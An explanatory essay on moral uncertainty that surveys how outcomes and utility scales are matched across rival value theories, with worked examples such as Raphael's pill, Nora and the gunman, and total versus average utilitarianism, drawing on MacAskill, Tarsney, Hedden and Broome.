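# Matching outcomes across rival value theories: methods, invariance and hidden assumptions

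## Utility scales, credences and the matching of outcomes

A person who is unsure which of two theories of value is correct must still choose what to do. When the theories favour different options, the person has to weigh a gain on one theory against a loss on the other. This requires a *match*, a rule for which outcome under one theory corresponds to which outcome under the other. Philosophers study this problem as part of moral uncertainty. Economists study a closely related problem in social choice, the theory of how to combine several people's preferences into one ranking. Most of the mathematics is simple, but it is easy to make a match without noticing, and two people with the same beliefs and options can make opposite choices because they matched the theories differently.

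In an example from Riedener's *Uncertain Values* (2021), Raphael has one pill, which he can use to relieve either Martha's mild headache or the much greater pain of Baldwin, a donkey. He is torn between a speciesist theory, on which helping Martha is better, and a non-speciesist theory, on which helping Baldwin is better. The speciesist theory happens to be true, but Raphael doesn't know this, so it can't help him decide.

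Raphael can choose between two *options*, treating Martha and treating Baldwin. An *outcome* is the result of a choice, described in as much detail as comparing the theories requires. "A patient feels better" would be too coarse here, since the theories differ over which patient's relief is worth more. A *utility function* is the set of numbers that a value theory assigns to outcomes or options, with higher numbers for better ones. A *credence* is a degree of belief in a theory, from 0 to 1. Raphael knows exactly what the pill will do, so each option has a single outcome and he is uncertain only about value.

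### What a utility number means

The usual way to assign utilities uses lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) traces this method to Frank Ramsey and then to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We raise the chance of Cardiff in a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam until the traveller finds the lottery exactly as good as a sure trip to Bangkok. If this happens at a chance of 3/4, and we give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, then Bangkok must have a utility of 3/4.

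The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok is at 4, and these numbers represent the traveller's preferences just as well. Each new number is four times the old one plus one. In general, if u represents a set of preferences over lotteries, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b. This change is a positive affine transformation, like the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. It preserves ratios of differences. On both scales, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. It does not preserve the size of a step or the truth of a statement such as "Cardiff is five times as good as Amsterdam".

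A value theory that ranks lotteries consistently can be given numbers in the same way, with the same freedom. Some theories give only an order from best to worst. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) use a voting rule for these theories, because an order alone provides no amounts to add up.

### Expected choiceworthiness and the exchange rate

For theories that do assign numerical values to options, MacAskill and his co-authors defend a rule modelled on ordinary decision-making under risk. An option's *expected choiceworthiness* is the sum of the values the theories give it, each weighted by the credence in that theory, and one should choose the option with the highest sum. Their main argument is that one should handle uncertainty the same way whatever it is about. Someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of π should pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns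 a dollar if the digit is 7, even though the answer is a necessary truth. They also imagine a diner who doubts whether chickens are persons and can't tell whether her doubt is about chickens' experiences or about what it takes to be a person. It would be odd if she had to find out which before ordering.

With two theories, credence p in the first, and utility functions u₁ and u₂, the expected choiceworthiness of an option A is

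EC(A) = p · u₁(A) + (1 − p) · k · u₂(A)

The *exchange rate* k is the number of units on the first theory's scale that equal one unit on the second's. Many presentations leave it out, which amounts to setting it to 1.

Riedener assigns no numbers to Raphael's choice, but a table of four numbers in Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022) fits it well. We can set Raphael's credences at 0.6 and 0.4.

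| Option | Speciesist theory (credence 0.6) | Non-speciesist theory (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Treat Martha | 5 | 1 |
| Treat Baldwin | 4 | 4 |

Treating Martha scores 3 + 0.4k and treating Baldwin scores 2.4 + 1.6k, so the two scores are equal at k = 0.5. Treating Martha scores higher at k = 0.25 (3.1 against 2.8), but treating Baldwin scores higher at k = 1 (4 against 3.4). The change in k alone reverses the ranking, since the pill, the patients and Raphael's beliefs are the same in both cases.

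The threshold has a general form. Let D₁ be the amount by which one option is better on the first theory, and D₂ the amount by which the other option is better on the second. The choice flips at

k = (p / (1 − p)) · (D₁ / D₂)

Here D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 3. The threshold is 3 at a credence of 0.9 in the speciesist theory, and 1 at a credence of 0.75. Gustafsson's calculation for his version of the example takes the exchange rate to be 1, which is why the second option wins there only if the credence in the first theory is below 0.75.

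Adding a constant to one theory's values does not change the difference between the options. Adding 100 to both numbers in the non-speciesist column, for example, raises both options by 40k. Riedener notes that this holds only if the credences are the same whichever option one picks. In practice they are, because nobody chooses which theory is true. Multiplying one theory's values, however, does change the comparison. If the non-speciesist column becomes 10 and 40 while k stays the same, Baldwin's claim grows tenfold. Riedener points out that the scale is arbitrary for a single theory. But once the first theory has a scale, choosing a scale for the second implies a claim about how the two compare. With n theories, n − 1 such claims are needed.

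The exchange rate k doesn't affect the choice when the theories don't conflict. MacAskill and colleagues describe a diner, Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and risotto equally and thinks that animal welfare probably, but not certainly, has no moral value. The risotto is better on one view and worse on neither, so it ranks higher at every positive k.

When theories conflict, a carelessly chosen k can decide the verdict. Brian Hedden, whom MacAskill and colleagues quote, imagines a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 to 24 billion and halve average happiness. Total happiness would double, so the policy is good on total utilitarianism and bad on average utilitarianism. If average happiness starts at h, the total rises by 6 billion h and the average falls by half of h. If one unit of average happiness also counts the same as one unit of total happiness, the stakes are 12 billion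 times larger on the total view, and a person would need to be more than 99.9999999916% sure of the average view to reject the policy. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* likewise objects that adding up raw numbers makes total utilitarianism win by default, however unlikely one thinks it is. Gustafsson finds the one-to-one rate implausible and every other rate arbitrary.

His general point is that theories typically include no statement of how their values compare with those of rivals, so someone who partly believes each theory isn't committed to any rate for converting between their values. MacAskill and colleagues reply that hard pairs show only that some comparisons fail, and that other pairs are easy to compare. That seems right, but it doesn't explain where k comes from in the easy cases.

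One answer is to work backwards from a judgement about the options to the exchange rate. If Raphael, at credence 0.6, judges the two options equally good, his exchange rate must be 0.5. Riedener uses this method to define comparisons between theories. He assumes that the overall ranking of options under uncertainty and each theory's own ranking satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that the overall ranking never goes against a ranking on which all the theories agree. A single family of numbers then represents all of these rankings, and comparisons between theories are defined as whatever those numbers imply. In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney objects that an earlier proposal of this kind, by Jacob Ross, leaves the rate unexplained. Working backwards is also little help to someone who turned to the calculation because they had no judgement about the case.

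Doing without k creates its own problem. Under My Favourite Theory, people follow whichever theory they believe most, so they need no exchange rate. Gustafsson, who once defended this rule, now argues against it with the same four numbers. Suppose Raphael begins with equal credences and is about to read an argument that will raise one of them to 0.6, with even odds on which. If the speciesist theory gains, he will face the table above. If the other theory gains, he will face the mirror image, where one option is worth 5 on the non-speciesist theory and 1 on the speciesist theory, and the other is worth 4 on both. Following My Favourite Theory, he will reject the safe 4 in both cases. If the speciesist theory is true, the argument he reads will favour it with probability 0.6, so this plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 in expectation, against 4 for playing safe. The expected values are the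 same if the non-speciesist theory is true. Raphael can therefore know in advance that the plan is worse on both theories, without comparing a value on one with a value on the other.

### Same outcome, same value

Matching outcomes across two theories involves two decisions that are easily confused. The first is which outcome under one theory is the same as which outcome under the other. The second is which outcomes, if any, the two theories value equally.

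In Raphael's case the first decision is easy, because Baldwin's being free of pain is the same state of affairs whichever theory is true. Riedener builds this into his framework by making outcomes purely descriptive and assigning value to pairs of a theory and an outcome, much as a hike's value depends on whether it is sunny or raining. If outcomes instead included the theory, as in "Baldwin is free of pain and animal pain counts fully", the two theories would have no outcomes in common, and even the first decision would need a rule.

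The second decision is still open. Baldwin's row in the table has a 4 in both columns, but this doesn't show that the theories agree about how good his relief is, because adding 10 to every figure in one column would remove the match without changing the choice. Gustafsson similarly warns that, in his own results, equal figures on two theories have "no real meaning" without a comparison between them. Even real agreement about a single outcome would not help Raphael, because it fixes only the added constant, which never affects his choice. To fix k, he needs an *anchor* that covers two outcomes whose difference in value he takes to be equally large on both theories.

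In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, the first decision is beyond dispute and the second changes the numbers fivefold. Only humans count on one form of utilitarianism, while on another all sentient creatures count and an animal life is worth half a human life. The table gives three outcomes, with two scales for the second theory.

| Outcome | Humans only | All creatures, human lives worth the same on both theories | All creatures, same range on both theories |
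|---|---|---|---|
| No sentient creatures | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 humans | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| 100 humans and 800 animals | 100 | 500 | 100 |

The values in the last column are those in the previous column divided by five, so both columns represent the same theory. There is no doubt about which outcome each row represents. If a fourth outcome with 60 humans and 800 animals is added to their three, it is worth 60 on the humans-only theory. On the all-creatures theory, it is worth 460 on the first scale and 92 on the second. Suppose a person must choose between this outcome and 100 humans alone. With human lives as the fixed point, the person should choose the mixed population at any credence above 0.1 in the all-creatures theory. With equal ranges, the person should choose it only at a credence above about 0.36. Someone with a credence of 0.2 would therefore choose the mixed population on the first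 scale and the 100 humans on the second.

MacAskill and colleagues think that the first scale is the natural one, because the theories differ only over animals, and that a person who adopts it makes no mistake. Equal ranges can also be defended as a way to give each theory equal influence. They belong to a family of statistical normalisations that depend only on how a theory's numbers are spread. The choice of scale matters to anyone dividing money between causes. According to *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, holding the value of human welfare fixed tends to give other animals more priority than holding the value of animal welfare fixed.

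It would be convenient if theories that recognise the same good always gave it the same value. Tarsney explains why one can't simply assume so. His example is Clara, who is sure that pleasure has value and unsure whether beauty does. If nothing else divides her two theories, a unit of pleasure can reasonably count the same on both. But perhaps she believes that only pleasure matters if moral facts are independent of us, and that pleasure and beauty both matter if morality comes down to what we happen to care about. Then both theories still include pleasure, and there is no obvious reason to think that they give it the same degree of value. (Tarsney uses "exchange rate" for the trade-off between two goods, such as pleasure and beauty, inside one theory, which is a different quantity from k.)

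The gap between the two decisions is widest for theories that agree on everything except scale. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who used to think that her friends' and family's welfare mattered more than strangers' and now thinks that everyone's matters equally. She might have come to believe that special relationships add no value, so that her family's welfare counts for less than she thought. Or she might have come to regard everyone as kin, so that strangers' welfare counts for more. The two resulting theories rank every option alike and agree on every ratio of value differences, yet more is at stake on the second. This difference affects Sophie's choices only when she also has credence in a third theory. If she has 20% credence in the kinship view and 80% in some non-utilitarian theory, she will side with utilitarianism more often than if the 20% were in the view that special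 relationships add no value. A critic who thinks that a theory is nothing more than its ranking of lotteries will deny that there are two theories here. That dispute is about what a value theory is, so matching outcomes more carefully will not settle it.

The same problem arises when comparing two people instead of two theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two travellers could have the same preferences over destinations, and over lotteries between them, even if one thinks the destinations range from hellish to a dream come true and the other thinks they range from bad to quite bad. The problem also arises with reward functions, which assign numbers to a learning program's results to tell it how good they are. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that multiplying all the weights in a linear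 utility function by the same positive number does not change how it ranks outcomes. But *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) discusses agents that have a separate reward function for each ethical value, and to add those rewards together, a designer must decide how much a unit of one is worth in units of another.

A matching method can be assessed by asking what inputs it needs, whether it produces a pairing of outcomes, an exchange rate or both, which changes of description, scale or match leave the result unchanged, and what the method assumes. The equal-range scale from the table takes the two theories' numbers for a list of outcomes and produces an exchange rate. One unit of the all-creatures theory, on the scale where human lives count the same, is worth a fifth of a unit of the humans-only theory. Swapping the names of the outcomes doesn't change this rate, but removing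 the third outcome from the list raises it to 1, because both theories then run from 0 to 100. The method also assumes that no theory can have more at stake than another over the whole list, which a person who had come to care about animals might want to deny.

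## Matching outcomes by a shared description

The simplest method pairs each outcome with itself. We write one description of an outcome and value it under both theories, as we did with "100 humans and 800 animals" under the humans-only and all-creatures theories. This requires only a list of descriptions, and it produces a pairing of outcomes but no exchange rate. The method assumes that one list can be detailed enough for both theories, but the obvious list often isn't detailed enough.

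Suppose a gunman asks Nora where five people are hiding. If she lies, he will leave and all five will live. If she tells the truth, he will find and kill four of them, and one will live. Nora is unsure whether to accept a utilitarian theory, which here ranks outcomes by the number of survivors, or a strict theory, which ranks them only by whether she has lied. To apply the utilitarian theory, we need only two outcomes, "five live" and "one lives". On the strict theory, "five live" has no single value, since it is bad if the five live because Nora lied but not if they live because the police arrived first.

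### A list fine enough for both theories

Under any theory, two situations belong to the same group if no difference between them matters. The utilitarian groups are "five live" and "one lives". The strict groups are "Nora lied" and "Nora did not lie". To build the *common refinement*, we take the overlap of each utilitarian group with each strict group and keep every overlap that contains at least one possible situation. Here we keep all four overlaps.

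| Outcome | Utilitarian theory | Strict theory |
|---|---|---|
| Five live, Nora did not lie | 5 | 0 |
| Five live because Nora lied | 5 | −1 |
| One lives, Nora did not lie | 1 | 0 |
| One lives, although Nora lied | 1 | −1 |

The last row covers a lie that the gunman doesn't believe. Both rankings stay the same, because each new outcome has the values of the groups it came from. An outcome in utilitarian group A and strict group B has the values u₁(A) and u₂(B). Expected values also stay the same. For example, the chance of "five live" is the sum of the chances of the two outcomes it splits into, and both are worth 5 on the utilitarian theory.

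We can't use a coarser list, because any two rows differ in at least one column, and merging them would mean that some theory gives one number to outcomes it values differently. A longer list wouldn't change Nora's choice. If we split the first row by whether it was raining, each theory would give both halves the same number as before. Such splits do matter, however, to methods that set a theory's scale by counting outcomes.

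Nora still can't use the table to choose. Lying gains four survivors on the utilitarian theory and adds one lie on the strict theory. If her credence in the utilitarian theory is p and one lie counts for k lives, her choice flips at k = 4p / (1 − p), which is 4 at a credence of 0.5 and 16 at a credence of 0.8. At even credences, she should lie only if one lie counts for less than four lives. Jennifer Rose Carr has proposed spreading credence over normative hypotheses that aren't whole theories, to avoid comparing theories. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons* replies that this doesn't solve the main problem, because the comparisons of value still need a justification.

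### Which differences to record

John Broome argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that recording every difference between outcomes would make the rules of rational preference empty. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, sets out Broome's example of Maurice. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. His preferences go in a circle, so they violate transitivity, the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.

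We can remove the circle in Maurice's preferences by splitting staying at home into two outcomes: home without cowardice, when the alternative is Rome, and home with cowardice, when the alternative is mountaineering. He likes the first and dislikes the second. His ranking, from best to worst, is then home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, and home with cowardice.

But anyone can make the same move. Filipović imagines Herb, an investor who wants only a high return and prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. Herb can split "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", and then his preferences are no longer circular either. If anyone may split outcomes like this, no pattern of preferences can break the rule.

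Broome's answer was to split outcomes only when they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He called such a difference a justifier. Alternatively, we can keep the longer list of outcomes and require people to be indifferent between those that differ in no justifier. Broome used this argument against moderate Humeanism, which he also discussed in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). Moderate Humeans hold that no single preference is irrational but that some combinations are. Broome argued that they can't accept his restriction, because it makes some single preferences irrational, but that without it no combination of preferences is irrational.

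The drawback of the restriction is that we must make value judgements before we can describe the outcomes. In a variation that Filipović discusses, Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly for having refused to visit them. To decide whether silliness is a justifier, we need to know whether it changes the value of staying at home, and for that we need to know whether Maurice can reasonably treat the two ways of staying at home as different. If silliness counts as a justifier, it is hard to explain why Herb's feelings about Fiat don't.

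The circularity is worse when the question is which theory of value is right. On the utilitarian theory, Nora's lie gives no reason to prefer the first row of her table to the second, so they are one outcome under Broome's principle. On the strict theory they are two, so Nora can't determine how many outcomes there are without settling which theory is true. The version that requires indifference suits her better, since she can keep all four rows, with indifference between the top two required on the utilitarian theory. In practice, she should record a difference if it matters on any theory she gives some credence. Her theories then determine which differences she records, but each row remains a plain description.

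Other writers have looked for a test that doesn't rely on Broome's judgements about what is rational to prefer. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses one proposed by James Dreier. We ask Maurice to compare mountaineering with staying at home when the alternative was Rome, although nobody could offer him that choice. If he prefers staying at home, he does care about what he is turning down, and the split is legitimate. Mamou's counterexample is Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice, but because she gets homesick in Rome when she knows that she could have stayed at home. Nothing in her story suggests that she would pass Dreier's test, yet her choices seem as reasonable as his. Mamou concludes that decision theory assumes a description containing everything relevant to the agent, and can't be used to judge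 whether that description is legitimate.

Filipović would give up fine-grained outcomes and accept that rules such as transitivity hold only in some domains. That may keep the rules from being empty, but it doesn't help Nora, because nobody can state the strict theory's values on the coarse list.

The number of outcomes can also depend on the rule for evaluating risk. In a version of the Allais paradox from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Expected utility theory allows both preferences only if getting nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 is a different outcome from getting nothing otherwise. Lara Buchak's theory allows both with a single outcome of "nothing", because how much an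 outcome contributes to an option's value depends on the option's other possible outcomes. Someone who is unsure which of these two theories is right needs the longer list of outcomes, as Nora does.

### Outcomes that depend on who acts

So far, the strict theory has concerned only Nora's lies. A general ban on lying gives each person the aim of not lying herself, so people can rank the same outcomes differently. In *Relativized Rankings*, Hammerton distinguishes such position-relative rankings from position-neutral ones, which are the same from every evaluator's position.

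An example in *Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) shows that two people's rankings of the same worlds can be opposite. Suppose that in one possible world Nora violates someone's right and Omar violates no one's, while in another they change places. If each person must avoid violating rights, each ought to choose the world in which the other is the violator. Besides a shared description of the worlds, we therefore have to specify whose ranking we are using, which turns an outcome into a pair of a world and a person.

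Several philosophers have tried to restate theories like this one as theories about good outcomes, a project known as *consequentializing*. The basic method, given by Dreier (1993) in *Structures of normative theories*, is to build whatever features of an act the theory treats as relevant into the act's consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing moral theories*, argues that this method works for every plausible theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the project is appealing because it keeps the attractive idea of bringing about the best outcome while avoiding the counterintuitive verdicts of utilitarianism.

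The recipe helps someone match outcomes by supplying the missing column of the table. But it guarantees only that the restated theory gives the same verdicts about right and wrong acts, and many different columns would do that. In Nora's table, we could replace −1 with −1,000 without changing any of the strict theory's verdicts, but the theory would then have a thousand times as much influence on her choice. Brown compares the restated theory to a blue replica of a red house, built by someone whose job was to paint the original. The two theories agree about which acts are right, but the original theory may include no claim about which outcomes are good. *Going Algorithmic* treats the success of such restatements as a case of moral underdetermination, in which we can't tell from the verdicts alone which theory to accept.

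An absolute ban is even harder to put in the table. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes the restated ban on lying as one where each person assigns infinite disvalue to her own lies. If −∞ replaces −1, lying has an expected choiceworthiness of −∞ whenever Nora has nonzero credence in the strict theory, regardless of the number of lives or the exchange rate.

Brown proves that some theories resist restatement altogether. He defines a theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one ranking of possible worlds such that, in every choice, the permissible acts are those that lead to the highest-ranked world available, ties included. With finitely many alternatives in each choice, this is equivalent to three conditions:

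- *Agent neutrality*: given the same alternatives, the same ones are permissible whoever is choosing.
- *No moral dilemmas*: every choice includes at least one permissible alternative.
- *Dominance*: if x is permissible and y is not in some choice that includes both, then y is never permissible when x is available.

The hard part of the proof is recovering a consistent ranking from facts about permission. Brown counts y as at least as good as x if y is permissible in a choice between just those two. Suppose that y is at least as good as x, and z at least as good as y, but z is not at least as good as x. Then in a choice between x and z, z is impermissible and x must be permissible. By dominance, z is also impermissible when all three are available. So is y, since otherwise dominance would make z impermissible in a choice between y and z. By the same reasoning, x is impermissible too. None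 of the three is then permissible, which the ban on dilemmas rules out.

A *satisficing* theory, on which an outcome need only be good enough to be permissible, violates the dominance condition. In Brown's example, an outcome is permissible if its total well-being is at least 80% of the total in every alternative. If the available totals are 80, 100 and 120, then 100 is permissible and 80 is not. If we replace 120 with 60, then 80 becomes permissible, although 100 is still available. We could split the outcome with a total of 80 into "80 when 120 was available" and "80 when 100 was the highest total available", as Herb did with his shares. Brown rejects this for the same reason he rejects values relative to a person.

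His reason is that such values don't determine a single ranking. Nora chooses only among her own pairs of a world and a person, and Omar chooses only among his, so we could rank all of Omar's pairs above or below all of Nora's without changing what either of them may do. Brown concludes that the theory contains no single good that everyone ought to maximise. Nora's table still works, because she is comparing only her own options, but her theory's verdicts don't settle whether her lie is as bad as Omar's.

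### When theories have no outcomes in common

Each of Brown's outcomes is an entire possible world, so his outcomes are as fine-grained as possible. He also assumes that any person could face a choice between any worlds, though he concedes that this is unrealistic because nobody can choose a world in which they never existed. If we allowed only worlds that a person could really bring about, Nora and Omar might have none in common. Agent neutrality would then exclude nothing, because no two people would ever face the same alternatives.

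As in Raphael's case, two theories also share no outcomes if each outcome specifies which theory is true. Nora's four rows would become eight, each with a value from only one theory. Adding more detail would only split the rows further. To match outcomes, we would have to pair rows that differ only in which theory is true, which would give us back the original four descriptions.

Ordinary decision theory has a similar difficulty with outcomes that can occur only in certain states of the world. In Leonard Savage's theory, an act assigns an outcome to each state. To derive utilities, Savage assumed that every outcome has a *constant act*, which produces that outcome in every state. *Context-Dependent Utilities* (Gaifman and Liu, 2015) explains the difficulty with two of Savage's own examples. In one, Jane is going on a picnic and can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but she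 doesn't know whether the picnic will be near water or near a tennis court. Owning the bathing suit seems to be the same outcome in both places, but she would prefer it to the racket only near water. Savage therefore proposed describing the outcomes more fully, for example as "a refreshing swim with friends".

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane objected that the redescribed prizes are not available in every state. A constant act would have to give Jane a swim with her friends even at a picnic with no water. Gaifman and Liu find the same problem in Savage's omelet example. John has to finish an omelet that his wife started by breaking five good eggs into a bowl, and he doesn't know whether a sixth egg is rotten. A constant act would have to produce a good six-egg omelet even if the sixth egg is rotten. A coarsely described outcome, such as owning a bathing suit, can occur in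 every state, but its value varies. Describing it more finely makes its value steadier but means it can no longer occur in every state.

One could replace each outcome with an equally good sum of money. Gaifman and Liu object that Savage's theory was attractive mainly because it could evaluate outcomes that aren't sums of money. Money also isn't automatically constant across states, since a prize fixed in dollars varies in yen if the exchange rate depends on the state.

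Gaifman and Liu's own solution requires only the first six of Savage's postulates and two constant acts, one better than the other, whose outcomes we can call the good prize and the poor prize. A person who would rather bet on event E than on event F, with the good prize for winning and the poor prize for losing, must think E more probable. Savage's proof derives numerical probabilities from these comparisons. Utilities then follow much as they did from the traveller's lotteries. If the poor prize has utility 0 and the good prize has utility 1, an act ranked between them has a utility equal to the chance of winning a bet that is exactly as good as the act.

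The omelet can now have a utility without having to exist in the state where the egg is rotten. Suppose John thinks the egg has an 80% chance of being good, and an act gives him the omelet if it is good and the poor prize if it is rotten. If he finds this act exactly as good as a 60% chance of the good prize, the omelet's utility is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Gaifman and Liu's solution is limited to acts with finitely many possible outcomes, which excludes some infinite cases but covers any problem with finitely many events, acts and outcomes.

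If we put theories in the place of states, two shared outcomes would be enough, provided that Nora could rank bets whose outcomes depend on which theory is true. Her table contains only one pair of outcomes that both theories rank strictly in the same order. Five people living without a lie is better on both theories than one person living although Nora lied. The difference between these outcomes is 4 on the utilitarian scale and 1 on the strict scale, so if she treats them as the good prize and the poor prize, her exchange rate must be 4. She would then lie at any credence above 0.5 in the utilitarian theory. But she has no reason from the descriptions alone to think that the difference is equally large on both theories.

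## Fixing the scale where two theories agree

Nora could fix her exchange rate if she had a reason to think that the difference between her two agreed outcomes was equally large on both theories. This method is *anchoring*, and it has three steps. She picks two outcomes, a and b, that both theories rank in the same order. She assumes that a is better than b by the same amount on each theory. Then she solves this equation for k:

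u₁(a) − u₁(b) = k · (u₂(a) − u₂(b))

The choice of units doesn't affect the result. If we multiply every value in u₂ by ten, k falls to a tenth of its previous value, and k · u₂ stays the same. Other outcomes don't affect it either, whereas removing an outcome changed the equal-range scale for the humans-only and all-creatures theories. But a different anchor usually gives a different exchange rate, so most of the dispute is about the second step. According to *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Jacob Ross suggested picking two possibilities that the theories don't dispute and using the difference between them as the common unit. This is hard because theories can agree that one outcome is better than another without agreeing on how much better it is.

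### Total and average welfare

Suppose ten billion people each have a welfare of 8, and a policy would raise the population to forty billion and lower everyone's welfare to 4. Total welfare would rise from 80 billion to 160 billion, while average welfare would fall by 4. Total utilitarianism therefore favours the policy and average utilitarianism opposes it.

If everyone's welfare rises by one unit in a world of N people, total welfare rises by N and average welfare rises by 1, so both theories count the change as an improvement. If we assume the improvement is equally large on both theories, one unit of average welfare is worth N units of total welfare. The policy then loses 4N on the average view, measured in units of total welfare, and gains 80 billion on the total view. At equal credence in the two theories, the policy is better if N is below 20 billion and worse if N is above it.

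| Population of the anchor world (N) | Loss on the average view, in total units | Credence in the total view needed to favour the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | About 1 in 20 billion |
| 10 billion | 40 billion | 1/3 |
| 20 billion | 80 billion | 1/2 |
| 40 billion | 160 billion | 2/3 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁰⁰ | Certainty, less about 2 × 10⁻⁹⁰ |

Two of these anchors seem natural, and they give opposite verdicts at equal credence. One is the world as it is, with 10 billion people, and the other is the world the policy would create, with 40 billion. Averaging the two populations doesn't settle the matter, because the geometric mean (20 billion) makes the options exactly equal, while the arithmetic mean (25 billion) makes the policy worse.

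In *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden argues that choosing a scale for these theories means choosing the population at which the total view begins to outweigh the average view. In our example, at equal credence and with welfare falling to 4, that population is N plus 20 billion. Someone who anchors at 10 billion should accept the fall in welfare for any population above 30 billion, while someone who anchors at 40 billion should accept it only above 60 billion. Hedden grants that there would be some crossing point, since a larger population raises the stakes on the total view but not on the average view. He objects that nothing in either theory determines where that point is.

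The first and last rows of the table come from Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. If the theories agree about worlds with one person, total utilitarianism determines almost every real decision about population, even for someone who is much more confident in the average view. If they agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, average utilitarianism does instead. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord regard both anchors as partisan. The one-person anchor is easy to adopt by accident, because total and average welfare are equal in a one-person world, so anyone who adds up the raw figures has adopted it, as in Hedden's population example.

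### Agreement about ratios

In 2009 Andrew Sepielli proposed a stricter test for an anchor. We look for three outcomes A, B and C that both theories rank in that order, and for which they also agree about the relative size of the two steps:

(u₁(A) − u₁(B)) / (u₁(B) − u₁(C)) = (u₂(A) − u₂(B)) / (u₂(B) − u₂(C))

We then give each of the three outcomes the same value on both theories, which fixes the rest of each scale. This method is appealing because a ratio of differences doesn't depend on how we scale a theory, so the theories' agreement on that ratio can't be an accident of the numbers we chose.

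Hedden shows that the proposal contradicts itself. If three worlds contain one person each, with welfare of 10, 4 and 2 respectively, the step from 10 to 4 is three times the step from 4 to 2 on both the total and the average view, so Sepielli's rule gives k = 1. If each world instead contains two people at the same welfare level, the average view still assigns 10, 4 and 2, but the total view assigns 20, 8 and 4. The larger step is still three times the smaller one on both views, so the rule now gives k = 2. Worlds with N people give k = N, so the rule supports every row of the table at once. Tarsney reports that Sepielli gave up the proposal for this reason.

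Agreement about ratios is also much easier to find than it looks. For any two outcomes that both theories rank in the same order, the third can be an even chance of getting either. Every theory that evaluates lotteries by their expected value places this lottery halfway between the two outcomes, so the two steps are always equal. In Nora's case, the three would be five people living without a lie, one person living although she lied, and an even chance of the two. Sepielli's rule would then give her the exchange rate of 4 that she could already calculate from the first two outcomes, but it would give her no new reason to accept it.

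Sepielli later looked for agreement in the links between moral concepts instead. If two theories recommend the same degree of blame for an act, for example, perhaps they give equal weight to the reasons against it. Hedden replies that theories can disagree about blame for reasons that have nothing to do with how wrong the act is. On one theory, nobody may ever deserve blame because nobody has the right kind of free will. On some consequentialist theories, whether to blame someone depends on what blaming them would achieve.

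### Agreement about what is good

Tarsney proposes that we look at the content of the theories and ignore the pattern of their numbers. Clara's two theories agree that pleasure is good and disagree about beauty. Let a *hedon* be a unit of pleasure, and let an *aestheton* be the amount of beauty that is worth one hedon on the second theory. If Clara's credence in the pleasure-only theory is p, the expected value of an option O is

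EV(O) = hedons(O) + (1 − p) · aesthetons(O)

Pleasure counts in full because it has value on both theories, and beauty counts in proportion to her credence that it has value. Suppose she must choose between a playground that would produce 10 hedons and a sculpture garden that would produce 6 hedons and 8 aesthetons. She should choose the garden if her credence that beauty has value is above one half.

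The method extends to any number of theories that agree about pleasure, and it can also connect theories that have no good in common. Clara can compare a pleasure-only theory with a knowledge-only theory if she also has some credence in a third theory that values both, because the third theory sets an exchange rate between pleasure and knowledge. But Tarsney notes that this works only if all the linking theories use the same rate. If a unit of knowledge is worth three hedons on one of them and five on another, the knowledge-only theory gets two different scales.

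The formula also assumes that a hedon is worth the same on both theories, which may be false if Clara's view of what is good depends on whether moral facts are independent of us. Suppose she gives equal credence to moral realism, on which they are, and anti-realism, on which they aren't. She thinks the pleasure-only theory is 90% likely under realism and 10% likely under anti-realism. If a hedon mattered twice as much under realism, its average value would be 1.9 on the pleasure-only theory and 1.1 on the other. If her credence in the pleasure-only theory didn't depend on whether realism is true, the average would be 1.5 on both theories and the formula would still hold. Since it does depend on this, she needs a further exchange rate between a hedon's value under realism and under anti-realism, which she can't get from the good the two theories share. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral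 Risk*, accordingly counts a theory's metaethical commitments, and whatever else explains its values, as part of the content on which a comparison should rest.

The explanation behind a theory can affect how we compare it with another, even when both recognise the same good. Tarsney describes Simone, who is unsure whether everyone's interests count equally or whether those of people below some threshold of well-being count double. The second theory could either give extra weight to the badly off or reduce the weight of everyone else. If the badly off count double because deprivation is an additional evil, then the better off count as much as they do on the equal-weight theory. If they count double because people who have enough can no longer demand equal concern from others, then the badly off count the same on both theories.

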